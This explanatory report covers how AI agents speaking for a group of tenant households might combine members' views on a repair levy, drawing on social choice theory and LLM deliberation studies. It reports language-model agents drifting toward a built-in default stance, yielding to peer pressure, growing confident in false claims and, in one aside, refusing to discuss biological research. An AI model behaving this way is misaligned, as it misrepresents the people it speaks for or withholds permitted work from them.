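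If all nine households listen to one another equally but have λ = 1/2, each settles halfway between its own figure and 36.67 euros. The household that wanted to pay nothing ends at 18.33, and the one that wanted to pay 100 ends at 68.33. The group's average is still 36.67, so an agent that reported only the average would state the same figure for a group that agrees and for one whose members are up to 50 euros apart.

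Agreement can also fail because people ignore views that are too far from their own. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main models of this behaviour, which are called bounded-confidence models. In the Hegselmann–Krause model, all members update at once, each adopting the average of the opinions within a distance ε of their own. In the Deffuant–Weisbuch model, two random members meet, and their opinions move closer together if they are within ε of each other.

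In the Hegselmann–Krause model, the result for the levy depends heavily on ε. If households listen only to figures within 30 euros of their own, the five low-levy households settle on 8 euros and the four high-levy households on about 71. The average would then be at least 28 euros from what any household wants. If they listen to figures within 40 euros, all nine agree on about 34.60 euros after five rounds. They reach agreement through the household that wants 20 euros, the only one close enough to both camps to connect them.

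A little more tolerance doesn't always help, though. Starnini and colleagues report that the change from separate camps to agreement is irregular as the tolerance ε grows, and can even reverse.

### Language models don't reliably average

A designer might give each household its own agent, let the nine agents talk, and use the figure they agree on as the compromise. This is reasonable if the agents average, which they sometimes do. In *Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking via Large Language Models* (2023), agents that had to agree on a number mostly averaged when nobody told them what strategy to use. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) finds that discussions among agents largely fit the Friedkin–Johnsen model. Agents built on Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek V3 fit DeGroot's model as well, and those built on Mistral Large fit worst.

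On contested topics the results are worse. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026), Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues had 20 agents discuss subjects such as bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds. The agents ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, and their instructions specified how much weight to give their own and others' opinions. They usually came close to agreement, but not on the average of their starting opinions. DeGroot's model predicted whether an agent would end up for, neutral or against only 32% of the time, about as often as guessing. Groups that began mostly in favour of bitcoin could turn against it, while groups discussing veganism drifted towards favouring it.

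Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, tried to find out what was missing from the standard models. They ran discussions among 30 agents on climate change, vaccines and gun control, using Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, and fitted several formulas to the results. The most useful addition was a constant pull towards one opinion, b, which was the same for every agent:

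xᵢ(t + 1) = λ₁ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + λ₂ xᵢ(0) + λ₃ b

Adding the pull reduced the error in predicting the group's average opinion by up to 88%. Its weight λ₃ was between 0.17 and 0.37, while the weight on an agent's starting opinion never exceeded 0.04. The pull looks a lot like a default stance, although Probine and colleagues caution that it might partly reflect their prompts or how they measured opinions.

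A pull of this size would matter for the levy. Suppose the model is biased towards 50 euros, so that this figure has a weight of one quarter in each round and ordinary averaging makes up the rest. The nine agents' average would rise from 36.67 to 46.84 euros in five rounds, although no household had changed its mind.

Agents can even end up outside the range of opinions they started with, which is impossible with averaging. Dhayalkar measured how eight small models revised their confidence in a claim after hearing from another agent, and found that they sometimes became more confident, or less, than either agent had been. Pokharel and Dantu observed the same in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026), where groups of three agents diagnosed diseases from symptoms. Agents built on Llama 3.1 often became more confident in the correct diagnosis than any of them had been at the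 start. This is useful in diagnosis, but an agent speaking for tenants should not propose a levy higher than any household asked for.

Most of these models were small or already old at the time of the experiments, and newer ones may follow instructions to average more reliably. But there is no reason to take the risk when the agent already has nine confirmed figures and can calculate their average.

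### Bargaining over several issues

When a group has several issues to settle, meeting halfway on each can leave everyone worse off than a trade would. Suppose five households care mostly about when quiet hours begin, and the other four care mostly about where the bins go. Each side would rather get its way on the issue it cares about and give in on the other than compromise on both.

Suppose another association of nine members has a budget to divide between a lift and a garden. Five members each value spending it all on the lift at 10 and all on the garden at 4. The other four each value spending it all on the lift at 2 and all on the garden at 8. If talks fail, nothing gets built and everyone gets zero.

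Let x be the share of the budget that goes to the lift, and suppose that benefits grow in proportion to spending. Each of the five then gets a benefit of a, and each of the four a benefit of b:

a = 10x + 4(1 − x) = 4 + 6x

b = 2x + 8(1 − x) = 8 − 6x

The agent could look for the largest total benefit across all nine members:

5a + 4b = 5(4 + 6x) + 4(8 − 6x) = 52 + 6x

The total increases with x, so the whole budget goes to the lift. The five members get 10 each and the four get 2. If the factions were equal in size, the total would be the same for every x, so the larger faction's one extra member determines the result.

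In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed multiplying the two sides' gains instead, where a gain is what a side gets beyond what it would have if talks failed. The product is small if either side gains little, so the rule pushes towards a division. If the two factions count equally, the agent maximises

ab = (4 + 6x)(8 − 6x) = 32 + 24x − 36x²

The slope is 24 − 72x, which is zero at x = 1/3. A third of the budget goes to the lift, and every member gets a benefit of 6.

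If each member counts equally, the agent multiplies nine gains instead of two and maximises a⁵b⁴. It is easier to work with the logarithm, 5 ln(4 + 6x) + 4 ln(8 − 6x), which peaks at the same x. Setting its slope to zero gives

30 / (4 + 6x) = 24 / (8 − 6x)

30(8 − 6x) = 24(4 + 6x)

144 = 324x

so x = 4/9. Each of the five gets 6.67 and each of the four gets 5.33.

Counting members is usually better within one association, because counting factions rewards a faction for splitting up. If the five lift supporters registered as two factions with identical values, the agent would maximise a²b, and the lift's share would double from 1/3 to 2/3. Weighting factions equally makes more sense when two separate organisations have agreed to negotiate as equals.

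Nash's rule also works better than maximizing the total when members use different scales. If the four garden supporters multiplied all their values by ten, they would report 20 for the lift and 80 for the garden. Maximizing the total would then put the whole budget into the garden, but the Nash product would still peak at the same x, because multiplying one side's gains by ten multiplies every possible product by the same factor.

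It doesn't protect against more selective lies. With equal factions, if the four claimed the lift was worth nothing to them, its share would fall from 1/3 to 1/6, and their true benefit would rise from 6 to 7. They could get the same result by claiming that they would still have a benefit of 2 if talks failed, perhaps because they could plant the courtyard themselves. An auditor should therefore check what each side would really have without a deal as carefully as how much it values the options.

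### How much priority to give the worst off

Economists call a formula that combines members' benefits into one score a welfare function. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, used a family of them in a forerunner of the Habermas Machine. If uᵢ is member i's benefit, the score is

W = [ (1/n) Σ uᵢ^(1 − α) ]^(1/(1 − α))

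The number α sets how much the formula dislikes inequality. At α = 0, W is the average benefit, so maximising it gives the largest total. At α = 1 the formula as written doesn't work, and W becomes the nth root of the product of all the benefits, which leads to the same choice as Nash's rule with equal members. As α grows without limit, only the worst-off member counts. For the lift and the garden, the choices are:

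| Setting | Share for the lift | Benefit to each of the five | Benefit to each of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 (largest total) | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| α = 1 (Nash product over members) | 0.44 | 6.67 | 5.33 |
| α = 2 | 0.39 | 6.33 | 5.67 |
| Worst-off member only | 0.33 | 6 | 6 |

All these settings except α = 1 require the members' benefits to be comparable, so that a 6 represents the same benefit for every member. Bakker and colleagues assumed this "for simplicity". An association could give every member the same number of points to distribute among the issues, but that would treat their stakes as equal without showing that they are.

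Bakker and colleagues applied these functions to written statements for groups of four or five people. Their system drafted statements much as the Habermas Machine does, but it chose the draft with the highest combined score for members' predicted agreement instead of using the Schulze method. On questions that had divided the group, every member agreed at least somewhat with a generated statement in 41% of cases. When the researchers secretly left out some members' opinions, those members' agreement was about half a point lower on a seven-point scale, so the statements reflected the particular people in the group.

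The choice of welfare function did not reliably change average agreement or the agreement of the least satisfied member. Bakker and colleagues point out that the drafts with the highest average already did well with dissenters. The drafts were probably also too similar for the choice to matter, since the model had written all of them to win broad agreement. The choice can matter a great deal when the options differ and money is involved, as the lift and garden case shows. An auditor can rerun the selection with several values of α, and if the winner changes, the association should knowingly choose between the results.

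### When not to compromise

Some questions have no compromise position. The association can't partly allow the contractor to enter on Monday, and a third of the budget may not buy a lift. Discussion among agents won't create a middle position either. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, asked agents yes-or-no questions and told them how many of their peers had given the opposite answer. The agents kept their answer until disagreement reached a certain level, then switched abruptly. Gemini 1.5 Flash switched only when over 70% of its peers disagreed, while GPT-4o mini switched when a minority did, so the same group could reach a different answer depending on the model. A yes-or-no question is better settled by a vote, or as part of a trade in which the losing side gets something else it wants.

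Rights are also poorly suited to averaging. If a tenant who uses a wheelchair has a legal right to step-free access and some neighbours object to the cost, the agent shouldn't offer access on alternate days as a compromise. It can negotiate over who pays for the ramp and what the ramp looks like.

The agent also shouldn't split the difference on facts. If an engineer says that the roof can carry 200 kilograms per square metre and four households insist on 400, the roof could collapse if it is loaded to a compromise figure of 300. Averaging independent estimates of an unknown cost is different and often sensible, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. But agents that discuss a claim don't stay independent. Dhayalkar ran simulations of 10,000 agents based on the measured behaviour of eight models. The populations based on four of those models became confident of false claims.

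Finally, the midpoint can be worse than either end. Suppose patching a roof costs each household 20 euros a month and replacing it costs 60. A levy of 40 euros would pay only for the patch, and both sides would have reason to be annoyed.

In such cases the median's protection against lies can fail too. *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) studies what happens when members don't always prefer figures nearer their favourite. For example, one of the households that wants 60 euros for a new roof might otherwise want to pay as little as possible. The median is 20 euros if it answers honestly, but it can lower the median to 10, which it prefers, by claiming to want no levy. The agent should therefore ask what the money would buy at each level before looking for a middle figure, and let members choose among the amounts that pay for something.

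### Sample wording for a compromise mandate

If every amount would pay for some useful repair, the levy is a suitable subject for averaging. A mandate could read:

> You speak for the nine households on the attached list. Use only the preferences they confirmed on 3 March. State the average of their preferred levies, which is 36.67 euros a month, and call it a compromise. Do not replace this figure with one that you or other agents reach in discussion. Whenever you state it, say that no household proposed it, five would accept it and four find it too high. Do not call it a consensus, the majority view or what a typical household wants. If a household sends you a new figure, pass it to the association and do not recalculate the average. If someone offers a trade between the levy and another issue, ask every household how much each issue matters to it and what it would have without a deal.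 Give each household equal weight, however many factions there are. Do not offer a compromise on a yes-or-no question, a matter of fact, or anything to which a household has a legal right. If 36.67 euros would pay for no more than a lower levy would, say so and ask the households to choose between amounts that would each pay for more than any lower amount. This mandate ends on 30 June.

The households gave their figures before they knew how the agent would use them, so the mandate doesn't let the agent recalculate. Once they have read the mandate, any household that wants a different levy has a reason to exaggerate. If the association expects to set the levy every year, it should switch to the median with fixed amounts. That gives 40 euros here, and would still give 40 if the household that wants 100 claimed 190.

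## Reporting a division instead of a single position

Majority rule, consensus and compromise produced levies of 20, 25 and 36.67 euros a month. Only one household had any of these as its first choice. Five of the nine households want to pay 20 euros or less and four want to pay 60 or more, so any single figure leaves out the most important fact about the group, which is that it is divided. The agent could report that division instead.

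### When one position misdescribes a group

Suppose that eight households in another building want to pay 35 euros and one wants to pay 50. Their average is also 36.67 euros, which would suit almost everyone there. In the levy example, the same average matches nobody's wishes. If the owner knew that those households were split between 20 and 60 euros, they might offer a low levy now and a loan for the rest, which they would never think of from a single figure.

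The agent can check for separate camps by measuring how much better two positions fit the group's preferences than one. The distances between the households' preferred levies and the median of 20 euros add up to 270 euros. If the agent instead uses 10 euros for the five low-levy households and 60 for the other four, the total falls to 80, a drop of 70%. In a group spread evenly along the scale, a second position would cut the total by only about half. The original total also has to be large enough to matter. In the building where eight households want 35 euros, a second position removes the whole distance, but that distance was only 15 euros.

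### Four formats

| Format | What the other parties learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Main position with its margin and a minority statement | What the group chose, by how much, and why some members object | Awkward with more than two camps |
| Distribution of views | How many members hold each view | Gives no reasons and no answer |
| Short slate of statements | The main views in members' own terms | Can make small and large camps look equal |
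| Split vote | How many members are on each side, in a form that counts | Reduces the group's weight in the decision |

Including a minority statement is the smallest change to an ordinary mandate. The agent says that the households prefer 20 euros to 60 by five to four, then adds a few sentences from the four that lost.

Those four should write or approve the text themselves, because language models tend to summarise minority views less well. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, summaries represented people who thought they were in a minority less well than others, by up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Software that looked for opinions unlike the rest picked out a largely different group, with an overlap of under 10%. Most models represented that group less well too. An agent should therefore identify minorities from members' confirmed preferences rather than from who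 feels outnumbered.

Another approach is to seek agreement first and record only the objections that remain. In Cooper and Velásquez's *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), three simulated stakeholders argued about a dilemma, a moderator wrote one proposal that addressed all their requested changes, and each stakeholder accepted or rejected it. In the first set of scenarios, all three accepted 95% of the time. Only 1.6% of votes were rejections, mostly from roles whose interests the proposal harmed, and Cooper and Velásquez would pass these to a human. The stakeholders were all language models, though, and may have accepted proposals more readily than people would.

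A distribution is quick to produce but easy to distort. If the agent divides the range from 0 to 100 euros into thirds, it reports five households at the bottom, two in the middle and two at the top. The numbers seem to fall gradually, which hides the fact that no household chose an amount between 20 and 60 euros. In a small group, a detailed distribution also exposes individuals' answers, since the owner can probably guess who would pay 100 euros.

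### How generative social choice builds a slate

A slate is a short list of statements that together represent a group. The Swiss party agents blend factions' views into one text, which can raise coverage but hide disagreement. A slate can keep opposing views separate. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for writing a slate with a language model and proving a property of the result.

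Their method makes two kinds of request, or query, to the model. A discriminative query asks how highly a particular member would rate a particular statement:

Disc(i, α) = uᵢ(α)

A generative query, Gen(S, r), returns a new statement whose r-th highest rating among the members of S is as high as possible. With r = 1, it maximizes the highest rating that any member gives, and with r equal to the size of S, it maximizes the lowest.

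To represent n members with k statements, the procedure gives each statement an equal share of the members, n/k:

1. Ask for the statement with the best n/k-th highest rating among the members still waiting.
2. Add it to the slate.
3. Assign it to the n/k waiting members who rate it highest, and remove them.
4. Repeat until the slate has k statements.

The guarantee is called balanced justified representation. It rules out any group of at least n/k members who would all rate the same statement θ or higher but who each rate their assigned statement below θ.

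For any group of that size that agrees on such a statement, the proof depends on the first round in which the procedure removes one of the group's members. The whole group was still waiting when that round began, so there was a statement that at least n/k waiting members would rate θ or higher. The generative query finds the best statement by this measure, so the one it returned did at least as well. Everyone removed in that round, including the member of the group, therefore rates their statement θ or higher.

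### Nine households and three statements

With nine households and three statements, each statement represents three households. Suppose there are four possible statements, and the households would rate them as follows, from 0 (captures my view very poorly) to 6 (exceptionally well). The columns show each household's preferred levy.

| Statement | 0 (two households) | 10 (two) | 20 (one) | 60 (two) | 70 (one) | 100 (one) |
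|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No levy: the owner should pay | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A small levy for urgent repairs | 3 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| About 60 euros, to replace the roof | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| The owner should publish a cost estimate | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the first round, the third-highest ratings are 3, 4, 5 and 2, so the procedure picks the 60-euro statement and assigns it to the households that want 60 or 70 euros. Among the remaining six households, the small levy does best, with a third-highest rating of 4, so the procedure assigns it to those that want 10 or 20 euros.

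That leaves the two households that want no levy and the one that wants to pay 100 euros. With only three households left, the third-highest rating is also the lowest, and only the request for a cost estimate scores above zero. The final slate therefore contains a high levy, a small levy and that request.

This slate satisfies the guarantee, even though "no levy" is missing. The two households that want no levy are one short of the required three. They could form a group with a household that wants 10 euros, since all three would rate "no levy" at 3 or more. But that household already has a statement it rates 6, and the guarantee requires only one member of the group to be satisfied. If the agent presents this slate, it should show how well each statement fits the households assigned to it. Otherwise, the owner will think that three households care mainly about the estimate.

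A follow-up paper also called *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) replaces the fixed number of statements with a word limit. With 90 words for nine households, each household controls ten. The two that want no levy could pool their 20 words into a short statement of their own.

The word limit also helps show how large each side is. If nine people hold an opinion and one holds the opposite, two statements of equal length make the sides look equally large. Boehmer and colleagues' rule would give the nine people's opinion 90% of the words. But readers may not notice the difference in length, so the agent should state how many members each statement represents.

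### What happens when the model makes mistakes

The original proof assumes that the model answers every query perfectly. Boehmer and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for a model that makes errors, using a version of the procedure that sends more queries. They measure four kinds of error:

- β is the most by which a predicted rating can be wrong.
- γ is the support a generated statement gets, as a share of the best possible support.
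- δ is how far supporters' ratings of a generated statement can fall short of the level requested.
- μ is the share of the word limit that the model effectively uses when it searches for a statement.

The group then must be 1/(γμ) times as large to have a claim. Its best-served member may get a statement rated up to 2β + δ lower than the one the group agreed on.

Suppose that predicted ratings can be wrong by one point and generated statements get at least 80% of the best possible support, with no other errors. A claim that required three households now requires 3/0.8 = 3.75, rounded up to four. The four high-levy households all rate the 60-euro statement at 3 or more, so they still qualify, but they are now guaranteed only that at least one of them will have a statement it rates 1 or higher. Boehmer and colleagues also prove that no procedure can reduce the loss in ratings, and that the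 increase in group size is close to the smallest possible.

This guarantee depends on the model's largest error, so it can be worthless even when the average error is small. In Fish and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on the same seven-point scale. If a single prediction could be off by three points, the guarantee would allow a loss of six points, which is the whole length of the scale.

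For high-stakes decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest a check they call "trust, but verify". Participants vote on one another's statements as well as the slate, and the group adopts the slate only if none of the participants' statements reveals a violation. Nine households could do this in an evening without having to trust the model's predictions.

### Tests with people and with models

Fish and colleagues tried the method in August 2024, surveying 100 US residents about abortion and using GPT-4o to produce five statements. The model was bad at identifying which participants could agree, so other software grouped similar people and the model wrote a statement for each group.

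A second sample of 100 people then rated the statements. The researchers matched 20 people to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible. Of the 100, 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one gave a rating below "well". The matching inflated these ratings, but people didn't simply rate every statement highly. Their average rating was 2.74 out of 6 across all the statements they saw and 5.31 for the matched ones.

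The method did only modestly better than an ordinary prompt. When the researchers gave GPT-4o all the survey answers and asked for five statements directly, 78 people gave one of the top two ratings, and the average rating was 5.15. By the guarantee's definition, the largest group that would have preferred a statement from the other slate had five people with the new method's slate and nine with the simple prompt's. Violating the guarantee would have taken a group of 20.

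Boehmer and colleagues tested their version on three sets of drug reviews and one set of suggestions for improving a city. Between 5% and 19% of the alternative statements they sampled revealed a violation, compared with 13% to 68% for the four other methods. Slates of five statements with no word limit did worse, despite being two to three times as long, because five statements couldn't cover everyone. All the ratings came from another prompt to GPT-4o, so these results are weaker evidence about real people than the abortion survey is.

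For larger populations, Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, select a few simulated people whose answers represent everybody. The number of people to simulate grows very slowly with the population:

n = ln(2kN/δ) / (2ε²)

Here N is the population, k the number of answers, δ the permitted chance of failure (a different δ from the one above) and ε the slack in how large a group must be to have a claim. For eight billion people, ten answers, a 5% chance of failure and a slack of four percentage points, the formula gives about 9,000. (The paper gives this figure for three points, but its formula then yields about 16,000.)

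In tests on political questions and personal advice, the method satisfied the guarantee more often than random selection or standard clustering. Its success rate fell as the number of answers grew from three to ten, probably because more answers mean smaller groups to represent. The tests checked only whether the selected simulations represented the other simulations, not how well either group represented real people.

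### Splitting the group's votes

If a group has several votes in a joint decision, its agent can divide them in proportion to members' views. The clearest proposal concerns mutual funds, which pool many people's money to buy shares. A fund's manager normally casts all the votes attached to those shares. In *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025) would give each investor an AI agent that learns their preferences and predicts how they would vote.

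The fund then weights each prediction by the investor's stake. If investor i has put in sᵢ and would support a proposal with probability Pᵢ, estimated support is

Σ vᵢPᵢ, where vᵢ = sᵢ / Σ sⱼ

The fund could cast all its votes with the majority or split them in proportion to the support on each side. With a million shares and 62% support, splitting would mean 620,000 votes in favour and 380,000 against.

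Fulay and colleagues leave open whether to round each prediction to a yes or a no before adding them up. If every investor has a 60% chance of supporting a proposal, rounding first gives a predicted support of 100%, while adding the unrounded probabilities gives 60%. A fund that wants to report how its investors are divided therefore shouldn't round.

Nobody has tested this system. Fulay and colleagues set out a research agenda that ends with pilots at real funds. They also warn that the agents may predict votes better for some groups than for others, and that investors may stop paying attention.

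Large fund managers already let some investors influence how the fund votes, without AI representatives. Investors usually choose from a short menu of voting policies, and only 2% of those eligible joined Vanguard's pilot. According to Mondaq's *SEC IM Director Shares Views on Proxy Voting*, a director at the US Securities and Exchange Commission has praised such programmes and encouraged funds to use AI to analyse the proposals being voted on.

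### Does a divided report weaken the group?

The obvious objection to reporting a division is that it reduces the group's influence. Suppose nine households each have a vote at a meeting where the other 20 votes are 12 to 8 against a proposal. If the households support it by five to four and vote as a bloc, it passes by 17 to 12. If they split their votes, it fails by 16 to 13. In general, a bloc of w votes moves the margin by w, while a split vote moves it by only w(2s − 1), where s is the share of members in favour. Splitting therefore reduces these households' effect on the margin from nine votes to one.

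Evidence from investment funds supports the objection. In *The Proxy Voting Choice Revolution*, Brav, Li and colleagues (2026) estimated that sixteen close votes in 2024 and 2025 would have gone the other way if Vanguard's programme had covered all the money in its index funds. They also estimated that Vanguard's own votes would have decided the outcome less often. So far, the programme has had minimal effect.

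Gomtsian and Gosling (2026), in *The Emergence of Pass-Through Voting and its Implications for Shareholder Stewardship*, interviewed 46 executives, mostly specialists in how investors oversee companies. Many British and European fund managers feared that handing votes to investors would dilute their influence and make companies less willing to talk to them. Reporting a division could weaken the tenants' agent in the same way if the owner listens to it mainly because it controls nine votes.

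The other side can also use a reported division against the group. The owner could point out that four households already want to pay 60 euros, or offer those households a private deal. If the agent says only that some want 20 euros and others 60, the owner and the city will choose the figure.

But only the group's majority loses influence here. The four households on the losing side gain from a split vote, because their agent can no longer use their votes against them. Only 13 of the 29 voters in the meeting above support the proposal, so its failure reflects what people want. The case for splitting is stronger if the same members lose every time.

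Reporting false unity also deceives people who may rely on the report. If the agent says that "the households support 36.67 euros", the owner might sign a contract with a roofer and later find that four households refuse to pay. The owner would then have good reason to distrust the agent.

Much of this conflict disappears if the agent distinguishes what the group decided from what its members want. In a bitterly divided building, the agent can truthfully say "The households have voted to offer 20 euros" if the losers agreed to be bound by the vote, but it would be false to say "The households want to pay 20 euros." The agent can also keep private the most that each household would pay, since doing so doesn't imply that everyone agrees.

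### Choosing between one position and a divided report

An association can choose the format by answering these questions in order:

1. Do the other parties need an answer from the group, or information about it? If they only need information, report the distribution, or a slate if the reasons matter.
2. If they need an answer, have members agreed to be bound by one? If not, report the division, because a single position would promise cooperation that the agent can't deliver.
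3. Does the group have several votes that belong to its members individually? If so, split them unless the members have agreed to vote as a bloc.
4. Otherwise, would a single position hide separate camps? If it would, state the position with its margin and a minority statement. If not, the position and its margin are enough.

Gomtsian and Gosling conclude that handing votes to investors is most likely to help when investors' preferences differ strongly, when separating the votes from the talks with companies has few drawbacks, and when investors use the option selectively and with proper oversight. Their findings suggest that a group should also check how strongly its members disagree before splitting its votes, because a group whose members differ only slightly would give up bargaining power for very little benefit.

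The owner and the city need an answer on the levy, and every household will have to pay whatever the three parties decide. If the households have agreed to be bound by a vote and the association has a single voice at the meeting, the format depends on the fourth question. The households form two clear camps, so the agent should state the majority's figure and attach a minority statement. If the city were only collecting opinions before drafting a proposal, the distribution would be more useful.

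### Sample wording for a divided report

> You speak for the nine households on the attached list. Say first that they are divided: five want to pay 20 euros a month or less, four want to pay 60 or more, and none prefers an amount in between. The households have agreed to be bound by a majority vote. If the meeting needs one figure, state 20 euros, which they prefer to 60 by five to four. Then present the attached statement from the four households that want to pay more, without shortening or rewording it. Do not describe any figure between 20 and 60 as what the households want. Do not reveal which household holds which view, or the most that any household would accept. If the meeting decides to count households, report five for 20 euros and four for 60, and ask the households before you report a count on any other figure. Do not negotiate a separate deal for either side. This mandate ends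 on 30 June.

Without the ban on separate deals, the owner could offer the four high-levy households a better roof over their own flats in return for their support, and the agent would have to help one part of its group against the other.

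## Finding and limiting unequal influence

All the mandates for the levy give the nine households equal weight. Some households may still have more influence than others because their neighbours don't answer, their neighbours defer to them, or their agent argues better. An auditor who only checks the agent's arithmetic will miss this unequal influence.

### Members who don't answer

If the two households that want no levy never reply, the median of the remaining seven figures rises from 20 euros to 60, and the mean from 36.67 to 47.14. The majority also changes sides, as it did when the membership list left these two households out.

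For the mean, the size of the error depends on two things:

error = (share of members who didn't answer) × (mean of the answers − mean of the missing answers)

The error here is 2/9 × (47.14 − 0) = 10.48 euros. Seven of the nine households replied, a higher response rate than most polls get, but the mean is still off by more than a quarter. The error would have been close to zero if the two households that didn't reply had wanted about the same as the others.

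The agent can't calculate the error without the missing answers, but it can work out limits. If no household would want to pay more than 120 euros, the median for all nine must be between 20 and 60 euros, and the mean between 36.67 and 63.33. An agent that reports "60 euros, based on seven of nine households" should add those limits.

This particular gap affects other rules less. A levy of 25 euros still has six acceptances, because neither silent household would have accepted it. The compromise given by the median with eight fixed amounts rises only from 40 to 50 euros.

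Members may also stay silent because of their views. A household that thinks the owner should pay for the roof may see a survey about the levy as a trap and not answer it. In *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), the philosopher Iris Marion Young was concerned with the absence of whole groups. Chambers explains in *Public Reason that Speaks to People* (2007) that Young used "external exclusion" for processes that are formally open to everyone but attract fewer working-class people, women, disabled people and members of ethnic minorities.

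### Members whom others defer to

Now suppose that all nine households answer, but only after talking it over. The chair of the association wants a levy of 100 euros, and the others trust the chair's judgement. In DeGroot's model of repeated averaging, let every household give the chair's figure a weight of 0.36 and each of the other eight figures, including its own if it isn't the chair, a weight of 0.08:

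0.36 × 100 + 0.08 × (0 + 0 + 10 + 10 + 20 + 60 + 60 + 70) = 36 + 18.40 = 54.40

Because all nine households use the same set of weights, they arrive at 54.40 euros in a single round. If each household had been given equal weight, they would have arrived at 36.67 euros.

An agent that interviews the nine households after the discussion will hear the same figure from each of them. The median and the mean are both 54.40 euros, every household accepts it, and a check for separate camps finds none. The agent will therefore report unanimous agreement, even though five of the nine would have rejected that levy, judging by the ranges they gave before the discussion.

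In this example the chair also moves, from 100 euros to 54.40. A chair who stays at 100 euros does even better. If the others keep the same weights, they reach 92.35 euros after five rounds and continue towards 100.

Deference can be sensible. If only the chair has read the engineer's report, the neighbours should give extra weight to the chair's estimate of the repair bill. But the chair doesn't know better than a pensioner what the pensioner can afford. An agent can therefore ask members separately what they think the repairs will cost and what they are willing to pay.

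It is also hard to tell who produced an agreement from how strong it is. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people and AI agents described the same abstract shape in random pairs for 40 rounds, so that each group gradually settled on a shared description. The average similarity between members' descriptions ended at 0.695 in all-human groups and 0.725 in groups where 75% of members were agents. But by the researchers' measure, the concepts in the groups with 75% agents came entirely from the agents. People had been describing a rabbit, while the agents listed triangles and squares. Even when only a third of the members were agents, they supplied 61% of the words in the final description.

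These agents did not represent anyone, and agreeing on how to describe a shape is much less contentious than agreeing on a levy. Even so, the result suggests that residents who discuss repairs in a group chat with several AI agents may adopt the agents' framing of the question without noticing.

A leader can also prevail without persuading anyone. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) describes a simulated advisory group in which sceptical advisers moved the discussion towards tougher safeguards. The leader's judgement hardly changed, and the outcome matched the leader's original position, even though no adviser supported it as strongly as the leader did. Comparing the advisers' opinions before and after the discussion would not have revealed this, so an auditor should also compare the outcome with each member's starting position.

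### Whose speech counts

People may have less influence in a discussion because of how they talk or who they are. In *Against Deliberation* (1997), the political scientist Lynn Sanders argued that calls for reasoned discussion favour people who already sound reasonable. Sanders drew on jury studies, in which women, poorer people and people who weren't white spoke less and rarely became foreman. Levine, who teaches civic studies, quotes Sanders's stronger claim that others may ignore some people "no matter how good their reasons are".

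Young described a related problem, internal exclusion, in which people are present but not heard. Chambers sets out Young's case against treating calm, neutral speech as the standard. Calm speech can disguise self-interest as neutrality, and the standard tends to exclude people who speak differently, mostly the less powerful. Passion and metaphor can also help a speaker reach a particular audience. For example, a tenant's angry story about mould in a child's bedroom could contain a better argument for repairs than the chair's spreadsheet.

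Levine takes these concerns seriously but points out that powerful people often feel no need to give reasons at all, and that ordinary people have long demanded reasons from them. An agent that asks every household to explain its figure should therefore ask the chair as well.

Speaking time is easier to measure than respect. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) found in an experiment, reported in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, that women spoke less than men in most groups, often for less than 75% of the time that men did. The gap disappeared when women were few and the group decided unanimously, or when women were many and it decided by majority. Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant found in *Gender Inequality in Deliberation* that when women were few in a group that decided by majority, they had a negative balance of interruptions while speaking and then lost influence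 in their own eyes and in others'.

The aggregation rule can affect the discussion before a decision. An association where a minority hardly speaks could require unanimity to encourage them to speak more, but then any household could block the repairs. It could instead ask members to aim for unanimity and fall back on a vote. It is uncertain whether the minority would still speak more, since everyone would know that a vote was coming.

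Myers and Mendelberg (2013), in *Political Deliberation*, quote Sanders' view that if some kinds of people routinely speak more, "one democratic standard has fallen". They also describe measuring equality by whether a piece of information has the same influence no matter who brings it up. This is hard to test with people but easy with software, because an auditor can give the system the same argument under the chair's name and under a subtenant's, and compare the drafts.

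### Whose agent argues best

If members have their own agents, each can have a fluent advocate that never gets interrupted. This removes some of the inequality Sanders described, but members may still get different results depending on how they instruct their agents.

Anthis and colleagues measured this in 5,947 simulated discussions (they began 6,000, but in 53 a model refused to discuss biological research). In each discussion, five agents had to divide a budget among four priorities. On AI and privacy, for example, the priorities were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and paying people for their data. Each agent represented one of 368 personas, invented people whose life stories a language model had written. The agent interviewed its persona, then sent one message per round. After each round, a separate AI system called the Policy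 Writer revised a draft budget.

The researchers randomly varied six things:

- Length: the persona asked for messages of about 5 to 100 words.
- Cooperativeness, from 1 (push your views without compromising) to 10 (warm, open-minded and ready to change position).
- Analytical style, from 1 (simple appeals to emotion and identity) to 10 (step-by-step argument with evidence).
- Numbers: the agent gave no percentages, argued for the persona's own percentages, or asked for exaggerated ones.
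- The agent's place in the speaking order.
- The model behind the agent: Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 or Mistral Large.

They measured influence by how close the final budget came to the one the persona wanted:

similarity = 100 − ½ Σ |bₖ − gₖ|

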